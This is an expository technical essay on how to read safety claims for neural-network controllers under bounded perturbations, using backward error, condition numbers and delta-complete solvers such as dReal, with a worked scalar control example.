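# Safety claims for learned controllers that hold up to a bounded perturbation, read through backward error

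## Safety claims with a perturbation bound, and the terms needed to read them

A learned controller is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes measurements of a physical system and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a motor voltage. Engineers call the physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot arm, the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop when they run together, with each one's output serving as the other's input. The state of the plant is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as its position and speed. The safe set contains the states that a designer or regulator accepts. A closed loop is safe if no run from a permitted starting state ever leaves the safe set.

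A safety proof is about equations, so it requires a mathematical model of the plant. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) sets up the model in the usual way. The controller is a function u = π(x) from the state x to the action u, and the plant model gives the rate of change of the state as a function of x and u. Substituting π(x) for u gives the closed-loop dynamics, which depend only on the state. Because a digital controller acts at intervals, the paper then replaces the continuous equation with one that gives the state at each sampling moment from the state at the previous one.

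Developers usually train the controller on such a model too. Song and his co-authors explain that training takes millions of operations, which could damage the real machine and would take far longer than in simulation, and that a half-trained network may issue dangerous commands. The same reasons count against checking safety on the machine. A safety claim also covers infinitely many starting states and histories of disturbances, and a trial run tests only one of each. A proof can cover them all, but it applies only to the model's equations.

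Checking the network alone does not remove the need for the model. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, points out that tools that check only the network cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time. Each action changes the next measurement, so a small error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

But a model never matches the machine exactly. Moggi, Farjudian and colleagues (2017), in *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, call such discrepancies unavoidable. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, give the example of a payload or a gust of wind changing an aerial vehicle's dynamics enough to compromise safety. Any departure from the system as modelled is a perturbation. It can occur in the state, the dynamics, the measurements, the controller's output, or even the formula that a solver checks.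 People therefore often call a controller "safe except under some bounded perturbation", but this phrase can mean three different things.

### Three statements behind one phrase

The most useful of them is that the closed loop stays safe under every perturbation up to the bound. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, build this into the definition of the system. Their model includes a set E of admissible perturbations, and one time step of length h takes the state x to

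x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·h, for any ε in E.

Here F describes the plant's own motion, u is the network and B is a matrix that determines how actions enter. Because ε can take a different value in E at each step, a single starting state leads to a set of possible next states, which leads to another set, and so on. The system avoids unsafe states only if none of these sets contains one at any step up to a fixed horizon. The full definition also requires every run to reach a goal. A claim of this form is called *safe with a margin*. It states a set of perturbations and covers the worst case within that set, but does not establish whether the system is safe under perturbations outside it.

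A much weaker statement is that the loop is *safe as modelled*, with no margin given. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, work with barrier certificates, a standard tool for proofs of this kind. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and that satisfies

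B(next state) ≤ λ·B(state)

at every state outside the unsafe set, for some constant λ between 0 and 1. The argument is short. A run starts with B ≤ 0, so after one step B is at most λ times a number that is not positive, which is again not positive. The same holds after every later step, so the run never gets to where B is positive. This is a complete proof, and it holds for unlimited time. However, the next state in it is an exact function of the present one, with no disturbance term, and so the theorem gives no size of departure that the conclusion would survive. There may be a margin hiding in the proof: if the inequality holds with room to spare and B changes gradually, a small enough push cannot lift B above zero. Somebody still has to work out how small.

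A provably safe controller can have a perturbation margin of zero. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot at distance p from an obstacle. It can only move forward or stand still, and it chooses a new speed v at least once every T seconds. It may pick any v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0, so it cannot cover more than the remaining distance before its next choice. This rule is provably safe, but it lets the robot use up the whole distance, and at p = 0 any forward error in speed causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because errors can push the robot forward in every cycle and it cannot back up. Giving the robot a reverse gear solves the problem. It can then choose v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest speed error, and the safety proof holds with the error included.

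This problem also arises outside toy examples. Teuber and his co-authors found that a previously verified control strategy for adaptive cruise control, in its version with continuous acceleration, did not tolerate perturbations of the controller's output. They had to modify it before they could prove safety under bounded errors. A strategy for avoiding collisions between aircraft had limited robustness even without modification.

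Some claims fall between these two statements. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) restricts the specification language so that everything expressible in it is robust to infinitesimal perturbations, without any explicit margin. That rules out cases like the forward-only robot, but it gives no number to compare with the strength of a gust of wind. A claim can also change from one statement to the other. Song and his co-authors first require that the states their system can visit, enlarged by a bound on the sampling error, stay clear of the forbidden states. They then observe that with a short enough sampling period, one can in practice drop the enlargement. That is often reasonable, but the resulting claim no longer has a stated allowance.

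In its last sense, the phrase means that the loop has *not been shown safe*, because a perturbation within the bound could make it unsafe. This result typically comes from an approximate solver. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) describes solvers that return either "unsat", meaning that no unsafe run of the model exists, or "delta-sat", meaning that one exists once the formula is relaxed by at most a tolerance δ. A solver can return "delta-sat" when the loop is already unsafe or when it is safe but close to being unsafe, so the result does not justify the claim "safe except under a perturbation of δ".

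A loop that is safe with a margin is also safe as modelled, because the margin includes the case of zero perturbation. The converse is false, and the robot is a counterexample. If some perturbation within the bound makes the loop unsafe, the loop is not safe with that margin, but it may still be safe as modelled. One way to find out which claim a speaker means is to ask what happens at half the bound. If the claim includes a margin, the loop is safe there. If the claim covers only the loop as modelled, no one has checked whether it is safe there. If the bound is a solver's tolerance, the loop might be unsafe at half the bound, or even with no perturbation.

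### Forward error, backward error and condition number

A controller may pass every check on the model and then fail on the machine. The closed loop may be so sensitive that a tiny discrepancy between model and machine was enough, or the model may have been poor. We cannot tell which from the failure alone. Numerical analysts faced the same ambiguity with computed answers, and their terms for it work well here.

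Let y = f(x) be the true answer to a problem f with data x, and let ŷ be the answer that some method produced. The forward error is the distance between ŷ and y. The backward error, as Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, defines it, is the size of the smallest change to the data that would make ŷ exactly right. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, measure both component by component, relative to the size of each entry:

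forward error = maxᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / |yᵢ|

backward error = min { ε : ŷ = f(x + Δx) and |Δx| ≤ ε|x| }

The inequality |Δx| ≤ ε|x| applies to each entry of the data separately. The condition number belongs to the problem and has nothing to do with the method. It is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of the largest value of

( maxᵢ |fᵢ(x + Δx) − fᵢ(x)| / |fᵢ(x)| ) ÷ ( maxᵢ |Δxᵢ| / |xᵢ| )

over all changes Δx with |Δxᵢ| ≤ ε|xᵢ|. In words, it is the largest factor by which a very small relative change in the data can grow on its way to the answer. The three quantities obey a rule of thumb:

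forward error ≤ condition number × backward error.

The rule holds to first order, so it omits terms the size of the backward error squared. For example, approximating √2 by 1.4 gives a forward error of 0.01421/1.41421, or 1.005%. Since 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, the backward error is 0.04/2, or 2%. The square root has condition number 1/2, so the rule predicts a forward error of at most 1.000%. The actual error is 0.005 percentage points higher because of the omitted terms.

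Backward error separates a sensitive problem from a bad method. Beuzeville and his co-authors note that either could cause a large forward error. If the backward error is small, the method has solved almost exactly the problem it was given, and the large forward error comes from the problem's condition number. A large backward error means the method is at fault, however well-behaved the problem is. The natural standard for "small" is the uncertainty in the data. Once the backward error is no larger than that, it is unreasonable to ask for a better answer, because the data are not precise enough to distinguish the problem that was posed from the one the method solved.

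The polynomial x² − ε has roots ±√ε, which merge into a double root at zero when ε = 0. Suppose a method for solving x² = 0 returns 0.0001. That number is an exact root of x² − 0.00000001, so the backward error is 10⁻⁸ while the forward error is 10⁻⁴. (These are absolute errors, because relative errors make no sense when the true root and the constant term are both zero.) The method introduced only a tiny error, but the root is very sensitive to changes in the constant term. A change of ε moves the root by √ε, so the magnification is 1/√ε, which is 10,000 here and grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero.

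Now suppose that a method for solving x² − 1 = 0 returns 1.1. That is an exact root of x² − 1.21, so the constant term has to change by 0.21 to account for an error of 0.1 in the root. Any change in the problem's data changes the root by only about half as much, so the error comes from a bad method.

These ideas owe most to the British numerical analyst James Wilkinson. In his Turing lecture, *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst* (1970), he recalled solving twelve linear equations to ten figures on a desk calculator during the Second World War. The last step of the elimination left so few significant digits that he expected at most six correct figures in the answer. Yet when he substituted the answer into the original equations, the two sides agreed to all ten. He told his taskmaster that he had the exact solution for a right-hand side that differed from the given one only in the tenth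 figure. This was a statement about backward error, though he did not yet have a name for it. According to Hammarling and Higham, he came to the method only later, first using it on programs for finding the zeros of polynomials and then recognising it as a general tool through work on eigenvalues. He credited the first such analysis to John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine in 1947.

Backward error depends on which data may change. In Higham's example, the inner product of two vectors, the backward error has a simple formula if only one vector may change, but not if both may. For some problems, no backward error exists. Multiplying a column vector by a row vector gives a matrix of rank 1, but rounding usually raises the rank of the computed matrix, and then no change to the two vectors can reproduce it. Similarly, if a plant model lets only a vehicle's mass vary, there may be no mass that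 reproduces the effect of a crosswind.

Unlike root-finding, safety also has a yes-or-no answer, so there is often no gradual change in the output to divide by. The safety margin of a closed loop instead measures the distance to the point where the answer changes. It is the size of the smallest perturbation, of a stated kind, that can make the loop unsafe. For a safe loop, this is the backward error of the answer "unsafe". *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* applies the same idea to neural networks on their own: the smallest input change that makes a network give a particular wrong output is a backward error, and it is also the best possible attack.

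Model error is also a backward error, the smallest perturbation to the model that lets it reproduce what the real system did. A loop with a small safety margin is fragile when the margin is small because of the loop itself, not because of the solver or the model. So when a controller passes on the model but fails on the real system, we need to measure both how far the model was from the real system and how far the loop was from being unsafe.

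### The running example

A plant with a single state variable is enough to put numbers on all this. Let

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w,

where x is the present state, x⁺ the state one step later, u the controller's action and w a disturbance, which may take a different value at every step. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and every run starts with |x| ≤ 0.5. The plant needs a controller. With u and w both zero, each step multiplies the state by 1.2, and a run from 0.5 goes through 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864 to 1.037, outside the safe set on the fourth step.

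Suppose an engineer trains two networks for the plant. Network A learns to copy the law u = −0.7x. With that law, the plant equation becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so without disturbance the state halves at every step. Network B learns to copy the gentler law u = −0.3x, which gives x⁺ = 0.9x + w. The numbers 0.5 and 0.9 are the loop factors. B's law has one advantage, which is that it needs smaller actions from the actuator. At x = 0.5 the action has size 0.15, compared with 0.35 under A's law. Under either law, an undisturbed run from 0.5 shrinks towards zero (0.25, 0.125 and so on for A; 0.45, 0.405 and so on for B). Both laws are therefore safe as modelled, though their safety margins differ.

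A network that copies a control law only approximates it. For example, *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) pairs a linear plant with a network of three hidden neurons that approximates the law u = Kx with K = [−1 2]. In the running example, let e(x) be a network's output at x minus that of the law it copies. The actual closed loop is then x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x) + w for network A and x⁺ = 0.9x + e(x) + w for network B, each with its own e. The loop factors 0.5 and 0.9 are exact for the linear laws but describe the networks only up to this error.

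## Reading a solver's answer: safe, or unsafe after a small change

To check a closed loop with a solver, an engineer usually writes a formula stating that an unsafe run exists: there are states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ such that x₀ is a permitted starting state, each later state follows from the one before it under the model, and at least one of the states is unsafe. If no choice of states makes the formula true, the model is safe for n steps. If some choice does, those states form an unsafe run that the engineer can replay. For many models of real machines, no solver can exist that always determines which case holds.

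### Why exact checking fails

Whether an algorithm can always give an exact answer depends on the functions in the model. In 1948 the logician Alfred Tarski published a method that decides any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. His method covers many simple plants, including the running example with its linear laws. But the model of a pendulum or a steered car also contains a sine, and adding sine makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every formula. Because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, a formula with sine can state that a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide every such question.

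This argument lets x range over infinitely many whole numbers, but a machine's state stays within limits. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) thought it plausible that "there exist" formulas about bounded variables are still undecidable when they contain only arithmetic and sine, but they left the question open. They proved undecidability for models that may contain any computable function. Their proof assigns each computer program a number that is zero if the program runs forever and positive if it stops. Running the program for long enough gives the number to any desired precision, but nobody has a general method for deciding whether it is exactly zero, because that would reveal whether the program ever stops. Numerical calculation can therefore show that a quantity differs from zero, but it cannot in general show that the quantity is zero.

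Exact verification is possible, though slow in the worst case, for neural networks that use only ReLU, which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a set of activation functions that includes the smooth sigmoid and tanh, verification is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether that theory is decidable, and the question was still open when the paper was written. *Verisig* (2018) shows that the special case of sigmoid networks with one hidden layer is decidable under mild assumptions.

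### A question that always has an answer

We can avoid this problem by letting the solver err in one direction, by a known amount. The δ-weakening of a formula makes it slightly easier to satisfy. It replaces every equation f = 0 by |f| ≤ δ and every inequality t ≥ 0 by t ≥ −δ, but leaves the variables' intervals unchanged. In their paper on delta-complete procedures, Gao and colleagues require such a procedure to stop on every formula with bounded variables, for any positive δ, and to return unsat only if the formula is false and delta-sat only if its δ-weakening is true.

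*δ-Decidability over the Reals* states the same result in terms of safety. The safety sentence negates the formula for an unsafe run. Its δ-strengthening replaces t > 0 with t > δ, which is harder to satisfy. The algorithm reports either that the safety sentence is true or that its δ-strengthening is false.

The strengthened safety sentence is false exactly when the weakened formula for an unsafe run is true. For example, let t be the distance from a vehicle to an obstacle, so that safety requires t > 0. The strengthened requirement, t > δ, fails when t ≤ δ. The original requirement fails when t ≤ 0, and weakening that condition also gives t ≤ δ. The same holds for longer sentences, because negation swaps "and" with "or" and "for all" with "there exists" but does not alter the size of the change to each inequality.

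A delta-sat answer is a statement about backward error. Gao and colleagues observe that the weakened formula is true exactly when the original formula can be made true by replacing each equation f = 0 with f = c, for some constant c of size at most δ. If some point satisfies |f| ≤ δ, let c be the value of f there, and f = c holds at that point. Conversely, any point where f = c satisfies |f| ≤ δ. A delta-sat answer therefore means that the verdict "unsafe" is correct for a formula whose constants differ from the given ones by at most δ, just as 1.4, an approximate square root of 2, is the exact square root of 1.96. In a formula for n steps, each step has its own equation and so its own constant, which can vary from step to step as a disturbance does. However, the constants are measured in the formula's units, so multiplying an equation by 100 changes which perturbations δ covers.

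When the formula is false but its weakening is true, both answers are correct and the solver may return either. Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021), in *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints*, point out that this overlap makes the problem decidable. The proof in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* shows why. It reduces a whole sentence to a single number α by turning "and" into a minimum, "or" into a maximum, and the quantifiers into minima and maxima over intervals. If α is positive, the sentence is true. If α is less than δ, the strengthened sentence is false. An algorithm cannot always tell whether α is positive, but it can always reach a correct answer by computing α to within δ/4 and comparing the result with δ/2. A result of at least δ/2 means that α is at least δ/4, so the sentence is true. A smaller result means that α is below 3δ/4, so the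 strengthened sentence is false.

### The proof on a grid

For "there exists" formulas, Gao and colleagues give a second proof, which is closer to what a solver does. Suppose the formula states that g = 0 at some point in a closed, bounded box. Every computable function on such a box has a computable modulus of continuity, a rule that takes a desired output accuracy and returns how close two inputs must be to guarantee it. The procedure in the proof uses this rule to find a distance ε such that g differs by less than δ/4 between any two points closer than ε. It then lays a grid over the box, fine enough that every point of the box lies within ε of a grid point.

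At each grid point the procedure computes g with an error below δ/8. If the computed value is below δ/2 in size at any grid point, the procedure returns delta-sat. The true value there is below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8, so the weakened formula is true. If the computed value is at least δ/2 at every grid point, the true value at each is at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8. Every other point of the box is within ε of a grid point, so g exceeds 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 there. Since g is nowhere zero, the procedure correctly returns unsat.

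In the second case, g stays more than δ/8 away from zero, so even the δ/8-weakening of the formula is false. An unsat answer from this procedure therefore comes with a margin of δ/8, measured on the formula. The definition of unsat doesn't require a margin, and another delta-complete procedure can return unsat without one.

The procedure is impractical as it stands because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it does show how hard the problem is. A single grid point that passes the test is enough for delta-sat, and checking one point is quick if the functions are quick to evaluate. With exponentials and sines, the problem is therefore NP-complete, as hard as deciding whether a formula in true-or-false logic has a solution. If the formula contains solutions of Lipschitz differential equations, whose rate of change cannot vary arbitrarily fast with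 the state, the problem can be PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Both results assume a limit on how deeply functions are nested, since evaluating a long chain of them can take exponential time.

The solver's answers also depend on bounds for every variable, including time. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2018) applies the same relaxation to stability, with the answers "stable" and "unstable under numerical perturbations bounded by δ". The problem is decidable when time and state are bounded, but the unbounded version remains undecidable even with the tolerance.

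### Branch and prune

Practical solvers replace the grid with interval constraint propagation. The solver evaluates a function on a whole box rather than at a point, and gets an interval that contains every value the function takes there. If this interval excludes zero, the box contains no solution and the solver can discard it.

Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0 with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. Where y is at least 2, the left-hand side lies between 1 − 16 = −15 and 2 − 4 = −2. That interval doesn't contain zero, so the solver can cut the range of y from [0, 4] to [0, 2] in one step, which is called pruning. When pruning achieves nothing more, the solver branches, which means it splits the box in two and works on each part. It returns unsat once it has discarded everything, and delta-sat if a remaining box is smaller than a preset size. An ordinary logic solver on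 top handles the "and"s and "or"s by choosing which equations must hold together.

The method is delta-complete only if the pruning step meets three conditions, and Gao and colleagues show what goes wrong when each is missing.

- Pruning must never enlarge a box. Otherwise the solver could keep restoring the original box and never stop.
- If a box survives pruning, the interval computed for the function on it must contain zero. Take x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], which has no solution. A pruning step that violated this condition could reduce the box to the single point 1 and report success, although the function equals 2 there.
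- Pruning must never remove a true solution. A solver that discarded every box at once would return unsat for every formula.

They state that these conditions are necessary and sufficient, but the argument also needs intervals that tighten as boxes shrink. A solver that always computed the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity would meet all three conditions and still report a solution of x² + 1 = 0. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) includes the tightening requirement in its definition of a computable function. Standard interval arithmetic satisfies it for the usual functions.

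### What the answers mean for network B

Network B's law gives the loop x⁺ = 0.9x + w. Suppose the disturbance never exceeds 0.09 in size. The engineer asks the solver whether some safe state has an unsafe successor:

there exist x in [−1, 1] and w in [−0.09, 0.09] such that |0.9x + w| > 1.

If no such pair exists, a run that starts in the safe set can never leave it. The worst case is x = 1 with w = 0.09, where the next state is 0.99. The formula is false and the loop is safe. The δ-weakening changes the final condition to |0.9x + w| > 1 − δ. The correct answers then depend on δ and on the range of w in the query:

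| Disturbance in the formula | Worst next state | δ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.02 | unsat or delta-sat |
| up to 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.001 | unsat only |
| none | 0.90 | 0.2 | unsat or delta-sat |
| up to 0.15 | 1.05 | any | delta-sat only |

At δ = 0.02, the weakened threshold is 0.98. The worst next state exceeds it, so the solver can correctly return delta-sat even though the loop is safe. At δ = 0.001, the threshold is 0.999, and the solver must return unsat.

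At δ = 0.02, the answer depends on the solver. The grid procedure compares computed values with δ/2 = 0.01, and the formula misses being true by exactly 0.01, so rounding determines the result. An interval solver computes that 0.9x + w lies between −0.99 and 0.99 on the whole box and returns unsat immediately. The procedure that Brauße and colleagues describe must also return unsat, because their definition of weakening leaves linear constraints unchanged and every constraint here is linear. To interpret a delta-sat answer, an engineer therefore needs to know both the value of δ and how the solver defines weakening.

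The row with no disturbance shows why unsat does not establish a tolerance of δ. A solver may correctly return unsat at δ = 0.2, and a reader might take this to mean that the loop withstands disturbances up to 0.2. But a disturbance of 0.15 moves the state from 1 to 1.05. The unsat answer is exact, but it concerns the formula as written, and that formula contained no disturbance. If the claim is that the loop tolerates disturbances up to 0.09, then w and its range must appear in the formula, as in the first two rows. An unsat answer then proves the claim at any δ. (It proves it for the linear law. The room left is only 0.01, which the network's own deviation from that law could use up.)

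### How much delta-sat counts against a system

Gao and colleagues think it matters little whether a delta-sat loop is already unsafe or only has too small a safety margin. They argue that, because δ can be very small, the solver is in effect detecting a lack of robustness, and that if small perturbations would make a system unsafe, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This argument is persuasive for a model that contains no disturbance, because a safety proof is of little use if a change of one part in a million could overturn it.

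The argument for rejecting a controller after a delta-sat answer is weaker when the formula already includes the disturbance. Suppose engineers have established that the disturbance w cannot exceed 0.09. Network B's law is then safe even under the worst disturbance. A delta-sat answer at δ = 0.02 means only that a disturbance of 0.11 would be too large, and rejecting the controller for that reason would count part of the disturbance twice.

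Gao and colleagues treat theorem proving differently. They say that "one-sided errors are not directly useful" there, because no question of robustness arises. An inequality that would fail with a slightly different constant is still a theorem. They advise reducing δ and trying again until the solver returns unsat. But a safety sentence is also a theorem, about a model, so an engineer needs to prove it and then argue that the model is close enough to the machine. For the proof, delta-sat means only that the work is unfinished. It is evidence against the machine only if the machine could undergo a perturbation of the kind and size that δ allows.

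A delta-sat answer comes with a candidate run. To try to find out which of the two cases has occurred, the engineer can simulate the unperturbed model from the same starting state. If the simulated run clearly enters the unsafe set, the loop is unsafe. If it stays safe, the question remains open, because another run might not. No general method can settle it. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* proves that whether a formula keeps its truth value under δ-weakening is undecidable wherever exact truth is undecidable.

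The remaining option is to rerun the solver with a smaller δ. If the formula stays false when weakened by some positive amount, the solver must return unsat once δ is smaller than that amount, as it does for network B at 0.001. If the formula is true, the solver will return delta-sat every time. *Generate and Verify* (2020), which uses a delta-complete solver to check neural perception systems, warns that repeated runs with smaller δ may never settle whether the formula is true.

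Franek and colleagues call a class of formulas quasi-decidable if some algorithm never returns a wrong answer and always stops on robust formulas, those whose truth value survives all sufficiently small perturbations. On other formulas it may run forever. For example, the claim that sin x = 0 has a solution between −1 and 1 is robust, because it stays true after a small change to either side of the equation. The claim that sin x = 1 has a solution between 1 and 2 is not robust, because it becomes false if the right-hand side rises at all. Their algorithm tries to decide the formula at one level of precision and doubles the precision whenever it fails.

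Network B's law with |w| ≤ 0.1 is a borderline case of this kind. Its worst next state is exactly 1, so the formula "some next state has size at least 1" is true, but any increase in the threshold makes it false. A quasi-decision procedure would stop if the disturbance bound were 0.09 or 0.11, but might run forever at 0.1. A delta-complete solver returns delta-sat at 0.1 and stops. The engineer must choose between a procedure that may not finish and one whose answer may not settle whether the original formula is true. Franek and colleagues justify the first choice by noting that engineers aim for robust designs, so the formulas on which the algorithm might run forever should rarely matter.

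Their result is narrower, covering only systems with at least as many equations as unknowns, or with inequalities alone, and they prove that this restriction cannot simply be dropped. The formula for an n-step run has n equations relating n + 1 states, which is too few, so someone must first eliminate the intermediate states by substitution. Robustness also depends on how the formula is written. The formula x − 1 = 0 is robust on [0, 2], but "x − 1 = 0 and x − 1 = 0" is not, because a perturbation can change one copy and leave the other unchanged.

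### Solvers in use

The standard delta-complete solver is dReal, an open-source program that uses branch and prune. For a sample query in its repository, with δ = 0.001, dReal returns a box of three intervals, the widest about 0.0007 across, where an exact solver would return a point. In general, such a box need not contain an exact solution. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, a companion program, dReach, translates bounded runs into formulas for dReal.

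The package page for dReal offers prebuilt Linux versions only for Python 3.6 to 3.9, and gitmoss.fyi's *dReal* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of formal verification tools, lists the program as not maintained. Researchers still build on it, however. *Checking δ-Satisfiability of Reals with Integrals* (2025) presents ∫dReal, an extension that handles formulas containing integrals of user-supplied functions.

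Delta-complete methods apply to neural networks because the common activation functions are computable. *Verisig* rewrites a sigmoid network as a system with continuous dynamics and discrete switches, for which reachability is decidable up to δ. Isac and colleagues note that deciding whether a network's output can reach a given level becomes NP-complete once the answer may be off by a small tolerance. *Generate and Verify* reports that dReal can represent convolutions, softmax and batch normalisation as well as tanh and sigmoid. It names scale as the main obstacle, so its method moves the checking from images to spaces with far fewer dimensions.

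Some checkers work on the network directly. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) introduced one called Charon, which *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) also describes. Charon tests whether a classifier gives the same label to every input in a region. It first searches for an input where another label scores at least as high as the intended one. If it finds none, it computes a set that contains all the outputs for the region and tries to prove the property from that set. If the proof fails, it splits the region and repeats both steps on each part.

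The search may miss a counterexample however small the region becomes, so this version might never stop. Anderson fixes this by accepting a near miss, which is an input where the intended label leads some other label by at most δ. Charon then always stops, and it either proves the property or returns such an input. The proof that it stops resembles the one for the grid. Repeated splitting makes the regions so small that all the outputs computed for a region lie within δ/2 of one another. If the intended label leads by more than δ at the input the search returned, no other output in the set can reverse the lead, and Charon proves the property for that region.

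Here δ is a difference between two of the network's scores, and the check covers only the network, without a plant. Charon is guaranteed to stop, but it may take a long time. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels that can all vary by the same amount, halving the diameter of a region takes 784 successive cuts, one for each pixel.

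## Saying what is perturbed, and in what units

A solver's δ has no unit of its own and takes the unit of whichever line of the formula it relaxes. Two engineers who write the same loop as different formulas can therefore choose the same δ and still ask about different perturbations.

In the last section, a solver with δ = 0.02 could correctly return either unsat or delta-sat for network B's query, |0.9x + w| > 1 with w up to 0.09 in size. Now multiply the inequality by 100:

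|90x + 100w| > 100.

The same pairs of x and w satisfy the rescaled constraint. But weakening now lowers the threshold from 100 to 99.98, and the left-hand side never exceeds 99, so unsat is the only correct answer. An engineer could make this change by accident by switching from metres to centimetres and leaving δ at 0.02, which would then mean 0.2 millimetres instead of 2 centimetres.

The effect of delta-weakening also depends on where a limit appears in the formula. Delta-weakening leaves the variables' intervals alone, so a disturbance range written as an interval stays exact. If the engineer instead lets w range over [−1, 1] and adds |w| ≤ 0.09 as a constraint, the solver may relax that constraint too, which lets the disturbance reach 0.09 + δ. Delta-sat then becomes a correct answer once δ exceeds 0.005 instead of 0.01.

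Splitting a run into steps can have a far larger effect. Take a loop that drifts slowly outwards, x⁺ = 1.05x, and follow it for 50 steps. The engineer can write 50 equations, one per step, or substitute each into the next and write the single equation x₅₀ = 1.05⁵⁰·x₀. Without weakening, the two versions allow exactly the same final states. With δ = 0.01, the single equation lets the final state deviate by 0.01. In the stepwise version, every step may add an error of 0.01, and the loop magnifies each error in all the steps that follow. The final deviation can reach

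0.01 × (1 + 1.05 + … + 1.05⁴⁹) = 0.01 × (1.05⁵⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 2.09.

To keep the deviation within 0.01, the engineer would have to set δ to about 0.00005. A loop that contracts accumulates less deviation for the same δ. With network B's factor of 0.9, the sum in brackets never exceeds 10, however long the run, so the deviation stays below 0.1.

Both versions are legitimate. The stepwise formula allows for a disturbance at every step, such as wind or sensor noise, and the composed formula allows for one error at the end. But a reader who knows only that δ was 0.01 can't tell which one the solver checked.

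Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) introduced dReach in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*. They warn that their perturbation is "purely syntactic", meaning that it is applied to the description of a system and not to its runs. In their bouncing-ball example, the same δ relaxes the equations for the ball's height and velocity. If the model uses metres and seconds, δ = 0.01 allows an error of a centimetre in one and a centimetre per second in the other. It also relaxes the equations for each bounce, so the ball may jump up or down by a centimetre on contact. The paper's quadcopter tests use δ = 0.01 too, for a state that includes both positions and angles. In metres and radians, that is a centimetre and a little over half a degree, and nothing in the method makes these two errors equally likely or equally dangerous.

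### When a small change to the formula is a small change to the system

In *Relating Syntactic and Semantic Perturbations of Hybrid Automata*, Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan (2018) worked out when all this matters less as δ shrinks. A hybrid automaton is a model with several modes, such as a heater's "on" and "off". Its state moves continuously within a mode and can jump to another mode when a condition called a guard holds. Roohi and colleagues relax every inequality in the automaton's description by δ and ask whether the runs of the relaxed automaton stay close to those of the original.

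An automaton can be safe as written but become unsafe after an arbitrarily small change to a guard. In one example, two clocks x and y start at zero and run at the same speed, and the automaton can enter an unsafe mode only when x < 2 and y > 2. The clocks are always equal, so it never does. If the guard is relaxed to x < 2 + δ and y > 2 − δ, the automaton can enter the unsafe mode at time 2 for any δ > 0.

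The other counterexample involves slow drift in an automaton that alternates between two modes. The automaton enters the first mode with x = 1 and y = 0, can leave only while x is at most 2, and resets x to zero as it leaves. It therefore spends at most one unit of time there, and y is at most 1 when it enters the second mode. It can return to the first mode only once y has reached 2, and it then resets y. It can reach an unsafe third mode only if y is already 2 when it enters the second. In the relaxed automaton, each visit to the first mode can last δ longer than the one before. With δ = 0.01, a hundred visits are enough to reach the unsafe mode.

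Roohi and colleagues exclude both cases by assumption. They allow only non-strict inequalities (≤ and ≥) between continuous functions, keep every variable in a closed, bounded interval, and fix the number of steps k in advance. Under these assumptions, for any distance ε there is a δ so small that every run of at most k steps of the relaxed automaton stays within ε of some run of the original.

For a single inequality, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, for some ε > 0 and every δ > 0, the weakened inequality had a solution at least ε away from all true solutions. Take a sequence of such points with δ shrinking to zero. The variables are bounded, so a subsequence converges. Its limit satisfies the original inequality because the function is continuous and the inequality is non-strict. Points in the subsequence therefore eventually lie less than ε from a true solution, which contradicts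 the assumption.

For dReach, the theorem means that if an automaton of this kind is safe for k steps, an engineer who keeps halving δ will eventually get the answer "safe". Network B's borderline case, |w| ≤ 0.1, shows why the inequality has to be non-strict. With "> 1" the formula is false, but every weakening makes it true, so the answer may never be unsat, however many times the engineer halves δ.

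The proof does not establish how small δ must be for a given ε, and the authors leave open whether this can be computed. For the loop with factor 1.05, we could find it by simple arithmetic. If an engineer needs to know how a disturbance of a given physical size affects a nonlinear plant with a neural network in the loop, they should include that disturbance in the model and use δ only for numerical error.

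### State, dynamics and topological robustness

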